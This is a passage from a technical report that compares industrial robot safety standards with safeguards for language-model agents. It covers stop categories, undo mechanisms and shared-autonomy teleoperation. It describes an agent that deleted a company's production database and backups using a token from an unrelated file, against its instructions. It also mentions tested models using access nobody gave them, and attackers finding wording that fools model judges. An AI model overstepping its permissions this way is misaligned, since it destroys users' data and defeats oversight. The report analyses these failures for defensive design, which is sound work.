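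The assessment would follow the same order of priority. For an agent, removing a hazard often means choosing a different way to do the task. Zhou and Zhang compare an agent that prepares a report from approved records on the company's own computers with one that sends a larger dataset to an outside analysis service. The outside service may need every permission it receives, leaving no unused permissions to remove. The company can then avoid exposing the data only by choosing the local method. A filter on outgoing data is the next best option, and an instruction in the prompt is the weakest, like the gloves and the warning.

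ISO 10218 applies to workplaces where public access is barred or restricted and the people near the robot are working adults. Many agents would fail this condition. An agent that reads public web pages or bug reports takes in text from anyone, so its risk assessment has to include people who want it to do harm.

Changes also need more attention in software than in robots. People can see a new gripper, but a supplier can change an online tool without changing its name or how an agent calls it. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service. They propose that developers keep a description of each tool's effects and compare versions, so that a new recipient or action triggers a review of whether existing permissions cover it.

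A new language model should trigger a review if the original safety case relies on tests of the old model, such as tests in which it ignored planted instructions. A case that relies only on an access token without write permission still holds, because the token works the same way with any model. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) add that a change in the agent's surroundings can also invalidate a safety case. They propose that every guarantee hold only within a certified range of operating conditions, and that an agent that leaves this range lose permissions or hand over to a person.

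### Failure rates for a judge that is a model

Robot engineers can quantify how reliable an enforcer is, and Bensalem and colleagues want to do the same for agents. They divide enforcement into three layers outside the model. The first checks a plan against the user's intentions and policies, the second checks whether present conditions allow the plan, and the third monitors its execution. If each layer works 99% of the time, all three work at once at least 97% of the time, even if their failures never overlap.

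That is far less reliable than a robot cell. If an agent carries out 100 plans a day, enforcement could fail three times daily. Bensalem and colleagues also leave open how to estimate the probabilities, because the steps in an agent's records depend on one another and conditions change after the measurements.

If an agent makes 60 tool calls an hour and one in 1,000 would do harm, it would attempt about 60,000 harmful calls in a million hours. To meet level d, the enforcer could miss only one of them. By this rough calculation, testers would need about 180,000 harmful calls without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the enforcer is good enough. FAVA, the guard that tracks data through a graph, missed about one in 90 of the actions it should have blocked, and other automated permission checks have missed far more.

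The main obstacle is that a performance level describes random faults, and better tests would not change that. Relays wear out and components overheat at unpredictable times, and engineers can estimate how often from records of thousands of identical parts. When a model misjudges an action, the error is usually systematic, meaning that the same kind of input tends to produce it again. The error rate then depends on which inputs arrive, and an attacker can choose them. A judge that misses one harmful call in 60,000 during testing may miss nearly all of them once an attacker has found a wording that works. Ray's experiment with a false claim of approval showed that this wording can be very short.

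Duplicating the judge helps less for the same reason. If two judges each miss 1% of harmful calls independently, both miss only 0.01%. If half of each judge's misses are shared, both miss 0.5%, 50 times as many. Models trained on similar data may well share mistakes, and an attacker will look for text that deceives both. Shared causes also limit how much a second channel helps in a robot, but there an engineer can find and fix a cause such as an overheated cabinet.

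Another difference is that tested language models have sometimes used access that nobody gave them, whereas a robot arm does not look for gaps in its speed limiter. The Machinery Regulation prohibits a machine from changing its own safety settings in hazardous ways, but the malicious attempts it mentions come from third parties.

### What process requirements can and cannot fix

Robots also have systematic faults. A programming error in a safety controller affects every copy of it, and data on component lifetimes can't predict such an error. The standards address these errors by setting requirements for how software is developed. ISO 13849-1 requires a written specification, reviews, testing and control over later changes, with stricter requirements at higher performance levels. The Machinery Regulation requires that errors in a control system's logic do not lead to hazardous situations,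 and gives no acceptable rate.

This reply works well for enforcers that apply fixed rules. A program that refuses transfers above $500 can have a short specification, and reviewers can compare every line of code with it. They can also test amounts just above and below the limit, attempts to split a payment, and what happens when the program crashes. Parkinson and colleagues' ceiling on dangerous combinations of permissions is similar, although people still have to label the tools correctly.

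The reply is much weaker for a model that judges whether an action suits the user's purpose. A developer can usefully control its training data, record its version and test it against known attacks. But no line of code contains the rule the model applies, so a reviewer has nothing to compare with the specification. Resisting known attacks also gives little assurance that the model will resist a new one.

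A company could still use such a model in a role that safety does not depend on, like the camera's role in Bajrami and colleagues' study. The model could block actions that the fixed rules allow, provided the remaining risk would still be acceptable with the model switched off.

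## Stopping, falling back and undoing

After detecting a violation, an enforcer still has to bring the machine to a safe condition. For a robot, this usually means stopping the arm, which takes time and can hurt someone if the arm stops in the wrong place. Halting a language-model agent is harder because its earlier actions keep having effects, although a program can sometimes undo them.

### Three ways to stop an arm

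IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The table shows each category with the uses that the robot maker Universal Robots lists for its arms.

| Category | How the arm stops | Motor power afterwards | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power at once and the brakes stop the joints | Off | Faults and exceeded safety limits |
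| 1 | The motors slow the arm to a standstill, then lose power | Off | Emergency stop |
| 2 | The motors slow the arm to a standstill and hold it there | On | Protective stop |

In a category 0 stop, each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category* warns that this can also wear out the brakes, and advises using a category 0 stop only when there is no alternative. This stop is suitable for faults because it works even if the motor controls have failed. A category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path but needs working motors until the arm is still.

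### Emergency stops, protective stops and restarts

A person triggers an emergency stop, usually by pressing a red button, while a sensor triggers a protective stop. Elektor's *Functional Safety and its Application to Automated Industrial Cobots* notes that ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only stop categories 0 and 1. Both categories end with the motors off.

An emergency stop is a backup because it works only if someone notices the danger and reaches the button, and nobody will do that in the half second before a collision.

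After an emergency stop, a person has to restart the robot by hand. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, releasing the button must not restart the robot, only allow it to be restarted. After a protective stop, the robot may resume automatically once the condition that triggered the stop clears, or wait for a person. On some arms, a worker can resume the job by nudging the arm, as Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* explains.

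Automatic restarts are convenient but depend on the sensor being right, as the accident with the cleaned light-beam sensor showed. A manual reset takes effect when the worker lets go of the button, so a button that has jammed down cannot restart the robot. The controller also blocks the reset unless every safety function and protective device is working.

### When stopping does harm

The arm in the earlier worked example needs 0.55 seconds to stop from 1 metre per second, and it travels 35 cm in that time. The separation formula includes this distance, but it doesn't cover what the arm does after it stops.

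A robot arm might trap the back of a worker's hand against a table and stop while pressing with 200 N. ISO/TS 15066 allows that force for the first half second but only 140 N after that, so the force becomes excessive if the arm stays where it is. At the stiffness the specification gives for a hand, backing off by 3 mm would remove the force. But after a category 0 or 1 stop the arm has no power to back off, and after a category 2 stop it holds its position. Somebody may have to release the brakes or push the arm away.

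Cutting the power can drop a load, for instance if the gripper is an electromagnet. A spring-closed gripper keeps its grip without power, even on a trapped finger. Engineers therefore have to choose how the robot stops for each application.

### How many tool calls follow a decision to halt

A software agent has an equivalent of stopping distance, which is the number of actions it completes after something has gone wrong:

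N = r × (t_detect + t_decide + t_revoke)

Here r is the number of tool calls per second. The three times are how long it takes to detect the problem, decide to intervene, and cut off the agent's ability to act. The formula resembles the term for how far a robot travels before its brakes engage. It has no braking term because an agent stops acting as soon as it loses access.

OpenAI's *Control Room* gives an actual figure for the last of these times. Control Room is a central system that tracks and stops jobs running models on the company's research computers. It halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. At an assumed rate of two calls a second, the job could make up to 70 calls in that time. If Control Room goes down, model output also stops, much as a robot loses power when its safety controller develops a fault.

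Detecting and deciding can take far longer. Fortune (2026) reports that under procedures OpenAI announced in August, monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. Staff must pause the job if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The next table combines these limits with the November halt time.

| Stage | Longest time | Calls at two a second |
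|---|---|---|
| Alerting staff | 30 minutes | 3,600 |
| Ruling out a false alarm | 30 minutes | 3,600 |
| Halting the model's output | 35 seconds | 70 |

In this worst case, the agent makes 7,270 calls, and less than 1% of them come after the decision to halt. Halving the time to halt would prevent 35 calls, while halving the time to raise the alarm would prevent 1,800. The total also grows with the number of agents. If an agent has started 20 sub-agents that each work at the same rate, the sub-agents alone could make 1,400 calls in 35 seconds.

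Revocation can also fail. A credential on a 20-minute lease, the longest Parkinson and colleagues suggest for writing, would then allow 2,400 more calls.

### Why the count does not bound the harm

A robot's stopping distance limits harm because the arm cannot hit anyone beyond it. A count of tool calls does not limit harm in this way, because a single call can delete a database, while seventy calls that read public bug reports may do no harm.

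The number of calls an agent makes after detection helps limit the total harm only if something else caps the harm of each call. If a payment service refuses transfers above $500, an agent that makes 70 more transfers can move at most $35,000. A shared budget like Mohammadi's could set a lower total that would hold however slowly the company reacts. Neither limit protects a secret, because even one call after detection could reveal it, so the program has to check each call before it runs.

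### What a halted agent leaves behind

Halting a model's output prevents new tool calls but does not necessarily stop a script that an earlier call started. Even when a halt does stop all the work, it may leave a company worse off than if the agent had finished. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database, copying each record and then deleting the original. If someone halts the work after 6,000 records, neither database is complete, and any program that reads only one of them will miss customers.

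The table lists common leftovers and what a safe resting state would have to include.

| Left behind | Why it matters | What a safe resting state needs |
|---|---|---|
| A half-finished migration | Other programs read incomplete data | Data that is fully in the old form or fully in the new one |
| Locks on files or records | Other programs wait for access | No locks that belong to the halted work |
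| Sent messages | Recipients may act on them | A list of what went out and to whom |
| Valid credentials | Other processes can still use them | No working credentials, including copies that sub-agents hold |
| Sub-agents and scripts | They carry on without supervision | No running process that the agent started |
| Queued actions | They may run after the restart | An empty queue, or a fresh check of each action |

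The order of the clean-up matters too. Releasing the locks before the data is consistent lets other programs read half-moved records. Revoking every credential first leaves no way to repair the migration, so the clean-up program needs its own credential.

The stop categories have rough equivalents for language-model agents. A category 0 stop would revoke all access at once, even if work is unfinished. A category 1 stop would bring the work to a consistent point and then revoke access. A category 2 stop would pause the agent with its access intact while it waits for an answer. Category 1 leaves the tidiest result, but a fixed program should do the tidying, because leaving it to the agent would give a deceived agent extra time to do harm.

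Permissions can outlast a task even when nobody has interrupted it. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents* that a stored credential can grant access long after the user meant it to expire.

Restarting is dangerous in software as well. In an incident report, OpenAI describes how a circuit breaker paused part of the system that assigns computers to its models. During the pause, other programs kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the circuit breaker released, all the queued changes ran at once and removed many of the model servers from service. The disruption lasted about 30 minutes. Ordinary automation caused it, but a language-model agent that resumes an old plan could make the same mistake. The agent should first check the current situation and then make a new plan.

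### Four ways to undo an action

Retracing a robot's path doesn't repair anything it has broken. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives dropped objects and collisions as examples of irreversible actions. The paper tests a separate layer of monitoring and recovery in 1,000 randomised robot simulations, where recovery means returning the robot to permitted behaviour, not restoring a broken part. When conditions changed during a task, the layer cut the rate at which the robot carried on unsafely from 100% to 22.2%, and 90.7% of recoveries succeeded.

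Software has four main ways to reverse an action or keep it from taking effect:

- A snapshot is a copy of an earlier state that a program can put back.
- A staged change waits in a holding area until somebody applies it.
- A transaction groups database changes so that either all of them take effect or none does.
- A compensating action offsets an earlier one, as a refund offsets a payment.

Staging and transactions are the safest because they keep a mistake from taking effect, but they protect only until the change goes live. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tried to reverse updates that an agent tool had made in SQLite, a common database program. The tool had committed each update before it returned, so the database's rollback command had nothing to undo.

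Compensation also works on outside services. *POLAR* (2026) describes how SagaLLM, a 2025 system by Chang and Geng, plans in advance a compensating action for each step of a workflow. If the agent books a flight and a hotel and then cannot get a car, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight. STRATUS instead keeps a stack of the actions it has taken and commits or reverses each group of changes according to a severity score. *POLAR* works out the recovery steps before the agent acts, so a person can inspect them before giving approval. All three systems depend on the compensation working, but a hotel, for example, may refuse a refund.

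### Restoring the agent's memory too

If a program restores the files but not the agent's record of its work, the agent may treat work that no longer exists as finished. If the program restores both, the agent may repeat the mistake. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores both together but keeps information from the failed attempt. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a tool for requesting a rollback, and the agent returns to the earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. The tool accepts only a reason and cannot change anything directly.

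An agent's effects on outside services are harder to handle. An agent that crashes after paying an invoice may pay it again if a program restores it to a point before the payment. It may also regain a permission that it had used up or lost. ACRFence, a 2026 prototype, logs irreversible effects to prevent such repeats. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares it with other recovery systems and concludes that none removes the need to reconcile effects that have already reached outside services. Many agents lack even basic recovery. Ding and colleagues, who reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and permissions, call rollback the rarest capability.

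### When undoing erases someone else's work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested what happens when a colleague edits a file after the agent does. They compared three recovery methods on four small text files. The simplest restores the whole saved file. A more cautious method does this only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. A three-way merge compares the saved, edited and current versions and tries to remove only the agent's changes. The results were the same for all four files.

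| After the agent's edit | Whole file | Only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further edits | Removes the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit |
| Colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| Colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

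The whole-file method restored the original file exactly in the two cases where it erased a colleague's work. A test that checked only for a return to the starting state would have counted both as successes.

Git, the version-control program that many coding agents use, had a similar problem. The documented way to undo an agent's commit is to step back by one commit. When a colleague had committed in the meantime, this removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place. The same command failed to restore a merge in progress, because it deleted Git's record of the merge.

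Even closing a browser tab cannot always be fully undone. When Waghmare and Sufi reopened a closed tab, Chromium and Firefox recovered unsaved text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three recovered unsaved text from a rich-text editor. These tests were small and hand-picked, so they show how recovery can fail but not how often.

### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental firms. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent deleted its production database, according to its founder, Jer Crane (*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

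The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found a credential that did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found a token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to the whole account. The agent then deleted the production volume and its backups with a single call. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

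The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't asked for. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the instructions did not prevent the deletion.

Crane restored a backup that was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars but the rental firms had no record of them, so he spent the day helping rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

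The data eventually came back, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), which quotes Crane's announcement of 27 April. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also reports the recovery. Railway keeps off-site backups for disasters, which probably made the recovery possible, but no customer could have counted on this. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told another customer, who had lost a volume through the same kind of call on 13 April, that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

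Even a halt that takes effect within 35 seconds of an order could have come too late to stop a nine-second deletion. A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion. Abdelwahab says that Railway already offered tokens limited to single projects but did not make that option obvious.

Railway's main remedy was to make the action reversible. Deletions through its dashboard already took 48 hours to become final, and Railway (2026) has extended this delay to deletions by programs. The user therefore has two days to notice a deletion and undo it. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so the delay would have been long enough, but noticing a Friday evening deletion on Monday would be too late. The delay also protects the data only if the token that can delete a volume cannot shorten it.

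### Which tool calls can be undone

Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for restoring a previous state exactly. Somebody must have recorded that state in full, the agent must already have permission to write it back, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. The table sorts common tool calls by these conditions.

| Tool call | Usual class | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a private file | Reversible | Needs a saved copy and no conflicting later edits |
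| Commit code locally | Reversible | Needs no merge in progress and no later commits |
| Delete a Railway volume | Reversible for 48 hours | Someone has to notice in time |
| Create a database table | Compensable | Removing it also erases any data that others have added |
| Buy something | Compensable | Depends on the seller's refund terms |
| Overwrite a database record without saving it | Irreversible | A saved copy could make it reversible |
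| Email an outsider | Irreversible | A correction cannot make the recipient forget the message |
| Publish a password | Irreversible | Changing it prevents further use but not what has already happened |

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 real agent tools more finely. They classed 333 as changing nothing, 31 as restorable, 18 as compensable, 39 as hard to recover and 115 as irreversible. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with help from an AI system, the new ratings matched the drafts for only 75 and were stricter for 67 of the rest.

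In one test, letting agents do anything reversible without asking would not have interrupted people less than a simple rule that separates reading from writing. Waghmare and Sufi used 1,209 recorded runs without attacks, all by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. Their system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, about 1.6 times per run, compared with 1,895 times for the simple rule.

Their system did better against attacks. In 29 runs, an attack succeeded and they could identify the harmful action. Their system would have asked for approval before that action in all 29 runs, compared with 18 for the simple rule. But the 11 extra cases came from treating web visits as a possible way to leak data the agent had already read, not from judging what could be undone. Saving a copy before eligible file changes would have removed only one of the 1,904 requests.

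## Blending human and machine commands in teleoperation

A machine that correctly infers what a person wants leaves fewer mistakes to undo. Roboticists have worked on this inference in assisted teleoperation, where a person steers a robot arm with the robot's help. The user might be someone with limited movement who wants the arm to fetch a cup. A joystick moves the robot's hand in only two or three directions at a time, but the arm may have seven joints, and the hand also has to reach the cup at an angle that allows a grasp. Controlling all of this with a joystick is slow and tiring. The robot could do much of the work if it were told which object the user wanted, but often it isn't.

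Teleoperation systems usually combine commands through shared autonomy, in which human input and machine decisions jointly determine each action. The operator and the machine can both influence the same movement, rather than passing whole decisions back and forth.

### From a joystick push to a movement

At each time step, the robot reads the user's input, infers their goal, decides how much weight to give its own prediction, and moves. Arbitration is the rule that sets this weight.

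Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation*, infer the goal by asking how much of a detour the user's path would be if a given object were the target:

P(goal | path) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−detour)

The detour is the cost of the path so far plus the cost of the best remaining path, minus the cost of the best path from the start. P(goal) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand.

Suppose a cup and a block are both 40 cm ahead of the robot's hand, the cup 30 cm to the left and the block 30 cm to the right, so each is 50 cm away. Suppose also that both objects are equally likely to be the target at first, and that each 10 cm of detour divides an object's relative likelihood by e. If the user moves the hand 10 cm straight towards the cup, the cup is 40 cm away and there is no detour. The block is now 48.2 cm away, so reaching it this way would be a detour of 8.2 cm. That makes the cup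 e^0.82, or about 2.3, times as likely as the block, a probability of 69%. If the user instead moves the hand 10 cm straight ahead, both objects are 42.4 cm away and the probabilities stay at 50%.

Dragan and Srinivasa noticed that some people steer directly at an object while others move in one direction at a time. Someone who moves forward first and sideways later would give the robot no useful evidence about which object they want for most of the movement. The robot could learn each user's habits, but if it helps too strongly while it is learning, it learns from the user's attempts to correct it instead of from how they normally steer.

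The robot can also mistake its own movements for evidence of what the user wants. If it moves the hand towards the cup and then treats the new position as evidence that the user wants the cup, the probability it assigns to its first guess keeps rising. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) avoids this by calculating the probabilities from the user's inputs alone.

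### Policy blending and hindsight optimisation

The field has two classic ways to turn these probabilities into a movement. In policy blending, which Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) set out in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, the robot predicts one goal and takes a weighted sum:

action = (1 − α) × U + α × P

U is the user's command, P is the movement the robot would make towards its predicted goal, and α is a number from 0 to 1 that generally rises with the robot's confidence. The user has full control when α is 0, and the robot does when α is 1. Many earlier methods fit this formula. For example, in a system that takes over near an object, α jumps from 0 to 1 at a certain distance from it.

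Hindsight optimisation, the method of Javdani and colleagues, does not pick a single goal. The robot chooses the action a with the lowest expected cost:

Q(a) = Σ p(g) × Q_g(a)

Here p(g) is the probability of goal g, and Q_g(a) is the cost of taking action a now and then heading for g optimally. The method is named for its assumption that the robot will learn the true goal immediately after this step. If the cost is the distance left to travel plus a penalty for departing from the user's command, the best action is roughly the user's command plus a push towards each object, weighted by the probability that the object is the goal.

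The next table compares the two methods for the cup and the block. The user steers straight ahead at 4 cm per second with the joystick, and the robot on its own would move towards an object at 10 cm per second. Confidence, and therefore α, is the difference between the two probabilities. The robot might favour the cup from the start because a camera shows the user looking at it.

| Probability of the cup | α | Policy blending (cm/s) | Hindsight optimisation (cm/s) |
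|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 4 ahead | 12 ahead |
| 75% | 0.5 | 6 ahead, 3 left | 12 ahead, 3 left |
| 100% | 1 | 8 ahead, 6 left | 12 ahead, 6 left |

When the user's goal is completely unclear, policy blending gives no help, while hindsight optimisation triples the speed because moving ahead brings the hand closer to both the cup and the block. Hindsight optimisation can help only while some movement suits both goals. If the hand is exactly between the two objects, the pushes towards each cancel out, and the user gets no help until one object becomes the more likely goal.

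The methods also differ when the robot is certain of the user's intention. With α at 1, policy blending ignores the joystick, so the user cannot correct the robot if it is wrong. Hindsight optimisation still adds the user's command, so the user can correct the robot. Some versions of policy blending cap α below 1 for this reason.

In experiments, researchers have measured confidence more crudely, as max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the predicted object and D is the distance beyond which the robot gives no help. This formula can give high confidence in the wrong object, because the hand may be close to something the user doesn't want. If D is 40 cm and the hand passes 10 cm from a cup on its way to something else, the robot's confidence that the user wants the cup is 0.75.

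### When two safe commands average to a collision

Suppose a post is straight ahead, and the user steers left around it while the robot plans to go right. Averaging the two commands with equal weight cancels their sideways parts, and the hand hits the post. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, proves that weighted averaging is in general not the best choice when safety, efficiency and agreement with the user all matter. It works well only if the user and the robot each have a single plausible course.

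A safety check that ignores any command predicted to cause a collision can discard information that only the operator has. In a thought experiment from *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016), a robot is heading for a service lift through a crowd waiting at another lift. Its operator hears that the crowd's lift is about to arrive, knows that a path will open, and steers straight ahead. The robot detects only people in the way, overrides the operator, and gets stuck at the edge of the crowd. Trautman's alternative is to consider several possible courses for the operator, the robot and the people around them, and choose the most likely combination.

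Hindsight optimisation can steer around the post if its cost function penalises collisions. The version that Javdani and colleagues tested used a simple cost function based on distance, so it had no protection against collisions.

### Faster help that people liked less

Dragan and Srinivasa tested policy blending with eight students, who moved their own arms to make the robot HERB reach for the farther of two objects. Their *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (2012) compares a timid mode, which never takes control from the user, with an aggressive one, which takes over once the robot's confidence in its prediction of the user's target passes a low threshold. In half of the tasks, the researchers made the robot start with the wrong prediction.

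On hard tasks with a correct prediction, everyone was faster with the aggressive mode and preferred it. With a wrong prediction, people clearly preferred the timid mode. Averaged over all the tasks, the aggressive mode took 19.4 seconds longer, which is a lot when the average task took about 28 seconds. That average is a poor guide to robots in use, because the researchers made the robot wrong half the time, but it does show how much time a confident mistake can waste. On easy tasks with a correct prediction, opinions were split, and some people chose the slightly slower timid mode because they felt more in control.

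Javdani and colleagues found a similar conflict when they compared hindsight optimisation with policy blending. Ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were significantly faster with hindsight optimisation and gave less input. Yet they tended to prefer blending, with an average answer of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer hindsight optimisation). With so few people, this preference was not statistically significant, but the researchers had expected the opposite.

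One participant admitted to being a little faster but disliked feeling that the robot had a mind of its own. The people who liked hindsight optimisation tended to let the robot do most of the work and only nudged it towards the right object. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot's movements. Some said they might come to like the faster method with more practice, but a single session could not test this.

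### Casper

The classic methods need a list of possible goals in advance. In a home, the robot also has to work out whether the user wants to pick something up, pour it or put it down. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) draws up this list with a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text. In the paper's example, a user moves a jar of pasta towards a laptop and a cooking pot. The jar is closer to the laptop, so a system that goes by distance would predict the laptop, but a vision-language model can use the general knowledge that pasta belongs in a pot.

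Casper works in the background while the user steers the robot. It uses one model call to list plausible pairs of an object and a skill, leaving out impossible ones such as putting something down when the gripper is empty. It uses a second call to pick the most likely pair based on recent camera images, which have arrows drawn on them to show how the gripper has moved. Casper runs this second call several times in parallel and counts how many answers agree.

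If too few agree, Casper makes no suggestion and the user keeps steering. Otherwise, it proposes the action aloud, and the user accepts or rejects it with a key. The robot carries out an accepted action by itself, then returns control to the user. In one test, a user was carrying a toy towards a basket and a bag. Casper made no suggestion after 40 time steps, when the direction was still unclear, and predicted correctly after 100.

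All the votes come from the same model, so they can share a mistake, but the user's key press is a separate check before the robot moves.

Thirteen people used a mobile robot to do three tasks with Casper, with full manual control, and with two earlier kinds of assistance, one based on the nearest object and one that updates probabilities from the user's past inputs. They completed 88.9% of the tasks with Casper and 76.4% with manual control. With the earlier methods they completed only 40.3% and 45.0%, so both were much worse than no assistance.

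Casper also scored higher than the alternatives on all ten satisfaction questions, unlike the faster method in Javdani and colleagues' study. A likely reason is that Casper asks before it acts. However, all the participants were able-bodied. People with motor impairments, whom such systems are meant to help, may judge the trade-off differently.

### Assistron

In *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the robot does the reaching and the user handles the delicate part. The user gives a spoken instruction, such as to put a grape in a drawer, and a vision-language-action model turns the instruction and images directly into arm movements. Song and colleagues observe that these models often interpret the task correctly but fail at the moment of contact, for example by dropping an object too early.

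Assistron therefore asks for the user's help when the model is about to open or close the gripper and a small network estimates from the wrist camera that contact is near. The joystick vibrates, a message appears on the screen, and the user guides the gripper. The user can also step in at any time by moving the joystick.

During this phase, Assistron combines the two inputs by Bayes' rule instead of averaging them:

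p(action | command) ∝ p(command | action) × p(action)

The second-to-last factor is highest for actions close to the user's command, and the last is the action's plausibility under the model. If going left and going right around an obstacle are equally plausible under the model and the user pushes left, the left-hand route becomes the most probable. A weighted average might steer between the two, toward the obstacle, which is the failure Trautman described. In a test with a single task, this method produced significantly shorter movements than weighted averaging and was significantly faster than unassisted control.

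In Assistron's main study, 17 novices had seven minutes to complete a five-part task, putting objects in their places. The model alone completed only 13.7% of the parts on average. The table compares the assisted and manual results from both studies. Casper's success rates are for whole tasks, while Assistron's are for parts of one task.

| System | Success, manual | Success, assisted | Time, manual | Time, assisted |
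|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casper | 76.4% | 88.9% | 256.0 s | 218.5 s |
| Assistron | 96.3% | 91.3% | 305.9 s | 324.5 s |

Assistron reduced users' effort but took slightly longer than manual control. Users were steering or speaking for 56.5% of the session, or about 183 seconds. That is about 40% less than the 306 seconds of manual control, although Song and colleagues say that it halves the time spent in active control. Users found Assistron easier and less tiring than the joystick, and even rated it as quicker. But they trusted it less and gave it a lower score for doing what they wanted. As in Javdani and colleagues' study eleven years earlier, users felt that they gave something up in return for help.

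People who were slow with the joystick saved the most time. This is encouraging for users with limited movement, but part of the effect is regression to the mean, because anyone who had an unlucky joystick run would look better on the next attempt with almost any system.

Assistron calls the user when contact is near. Unlike Casper, it does not measure the model's uncertainty about the user's goal. In one run, the user asked for the grape after the robot had opened the drawer, but the model kept the robot's hand at the drawer. The user had to notice this and pull the hand away.

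### Deleting a file or keeping it

Policy blending can combine any two movements because they always have an average, though sometimes a bad one. It doesn't work for a tool call that deletes a file, because there is no average of deleting the file and keeping it. If a language-model agent is 60% sure that its user wants the file deleted, deleting 60% of it would not help.

Hindsight optimisation transfers better because its formula averages an action's costs over the possible goals, and the action does not have to be a movement. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the user wants the file deleted. The table shows invented costs, measured in minutes of the user's time.

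| Action | Cost if the user wants it gone | Cost if the user wants to keep it | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it permanently | 0 | 120 | 12 |
| Leave it alone | 2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Move it to a recoverable folder | 0.5 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Ask the user | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Moving the file is the best choice because it is nearly right for both goals, just as moving straight ahead was for the cup and the block. Permanent deletion would be best only if the agent were more than 99.6% sure.

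Many actions, such as sending an email to a customer, have no recoverable version. If the example had no recoverable folder, the agent should leave the file alone when it is less than 50% sure that the user wants it gone, delete it when it is more than 99.2% sure, and ask in between. A question is therefore most useful when the user's plausible goals require different actions and a mistake would do serious harm. If every plausible goal requires the same next step, the agent can take that step and ask later.

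In Javdani and colleagues' method, the robot never asks the user questions. The method assumes that the goal will soon become clear, which is reasonable when the user has a hand on the joystick and keeps supplying evidence. They also expected users to find repeated questions frustrating. The user of a software agent often gives one instruction and then leaves, so the goal may never become clearer unless the agent asks. Developers who adapt the method for software agents have to add asking a question as a possible action, with its own penalty.

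The agent can also do more as it becomes more confident. If asked to clean up a project folder, it could first list the files and make a backup, which suits nearly any reading of the request. Once it has a better idea of what the user means, it could propose deletions and carry them out after the user answers.

As with Shi and colleagues' trust and risk scores, the confidence numbers may be unreliable. An agent that reports 99.5% confidence may be wrong far more often than once in 200 cases, so for permanent deletion, a fixed rule that requires approval is safer than a threshold on the agent's confidence.

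### Drafts and partial edits as a form of blending

One could object that people and software agents blend their work all the time. An agent drafts an email and the user rewrites half of it, or each edits a different part of a program. Staged changes also let a user accept some edits and reject the rest. The finished text can combine their work in almost any proportion.

Research on driving gives this objection some support. In *SAFe-Copilot*, Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues (2025) agree that averaging two paths can destroy the intention behind both, so their system combines plans described in words. In one scenario, a driver steers left around an open car door while oncoming traffic approaches. A vision-language model infers why the driver is steering left, compares this with the car's own plan, and merges the two into a safer manoeuvre. The system can also request human input when the car's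 candidate paths disagree with one another or change sharply from moment to moment.

In an online survey covering 40 such scenarios, 38 people agreed with the system's choice 92% of the time. In tests with a simulated driver that was right in only a quarter of cases, the system accepted every correct plan, but a fifth of the plans it accepted were wrong. The researchers have not yet tested it extensively with human drivers.

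Content can therefore be blended, but two sensible edits can still combine into a bad result. For example, a user might move a meeting from Thursday to Tuesday in the first line of an email while the agent adds a closing sentence about seeing everyone on Thursday. The edits don't overlap, so a program could merge them without detecting the contradiction. A person reading the draft would probably catch it, which is a good reason to keep the work in draft form for as long as possible.

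Sending the email is still all or nothing, so a draft postpones that decision but doesn't replace it.

### Tests of agents that can ask

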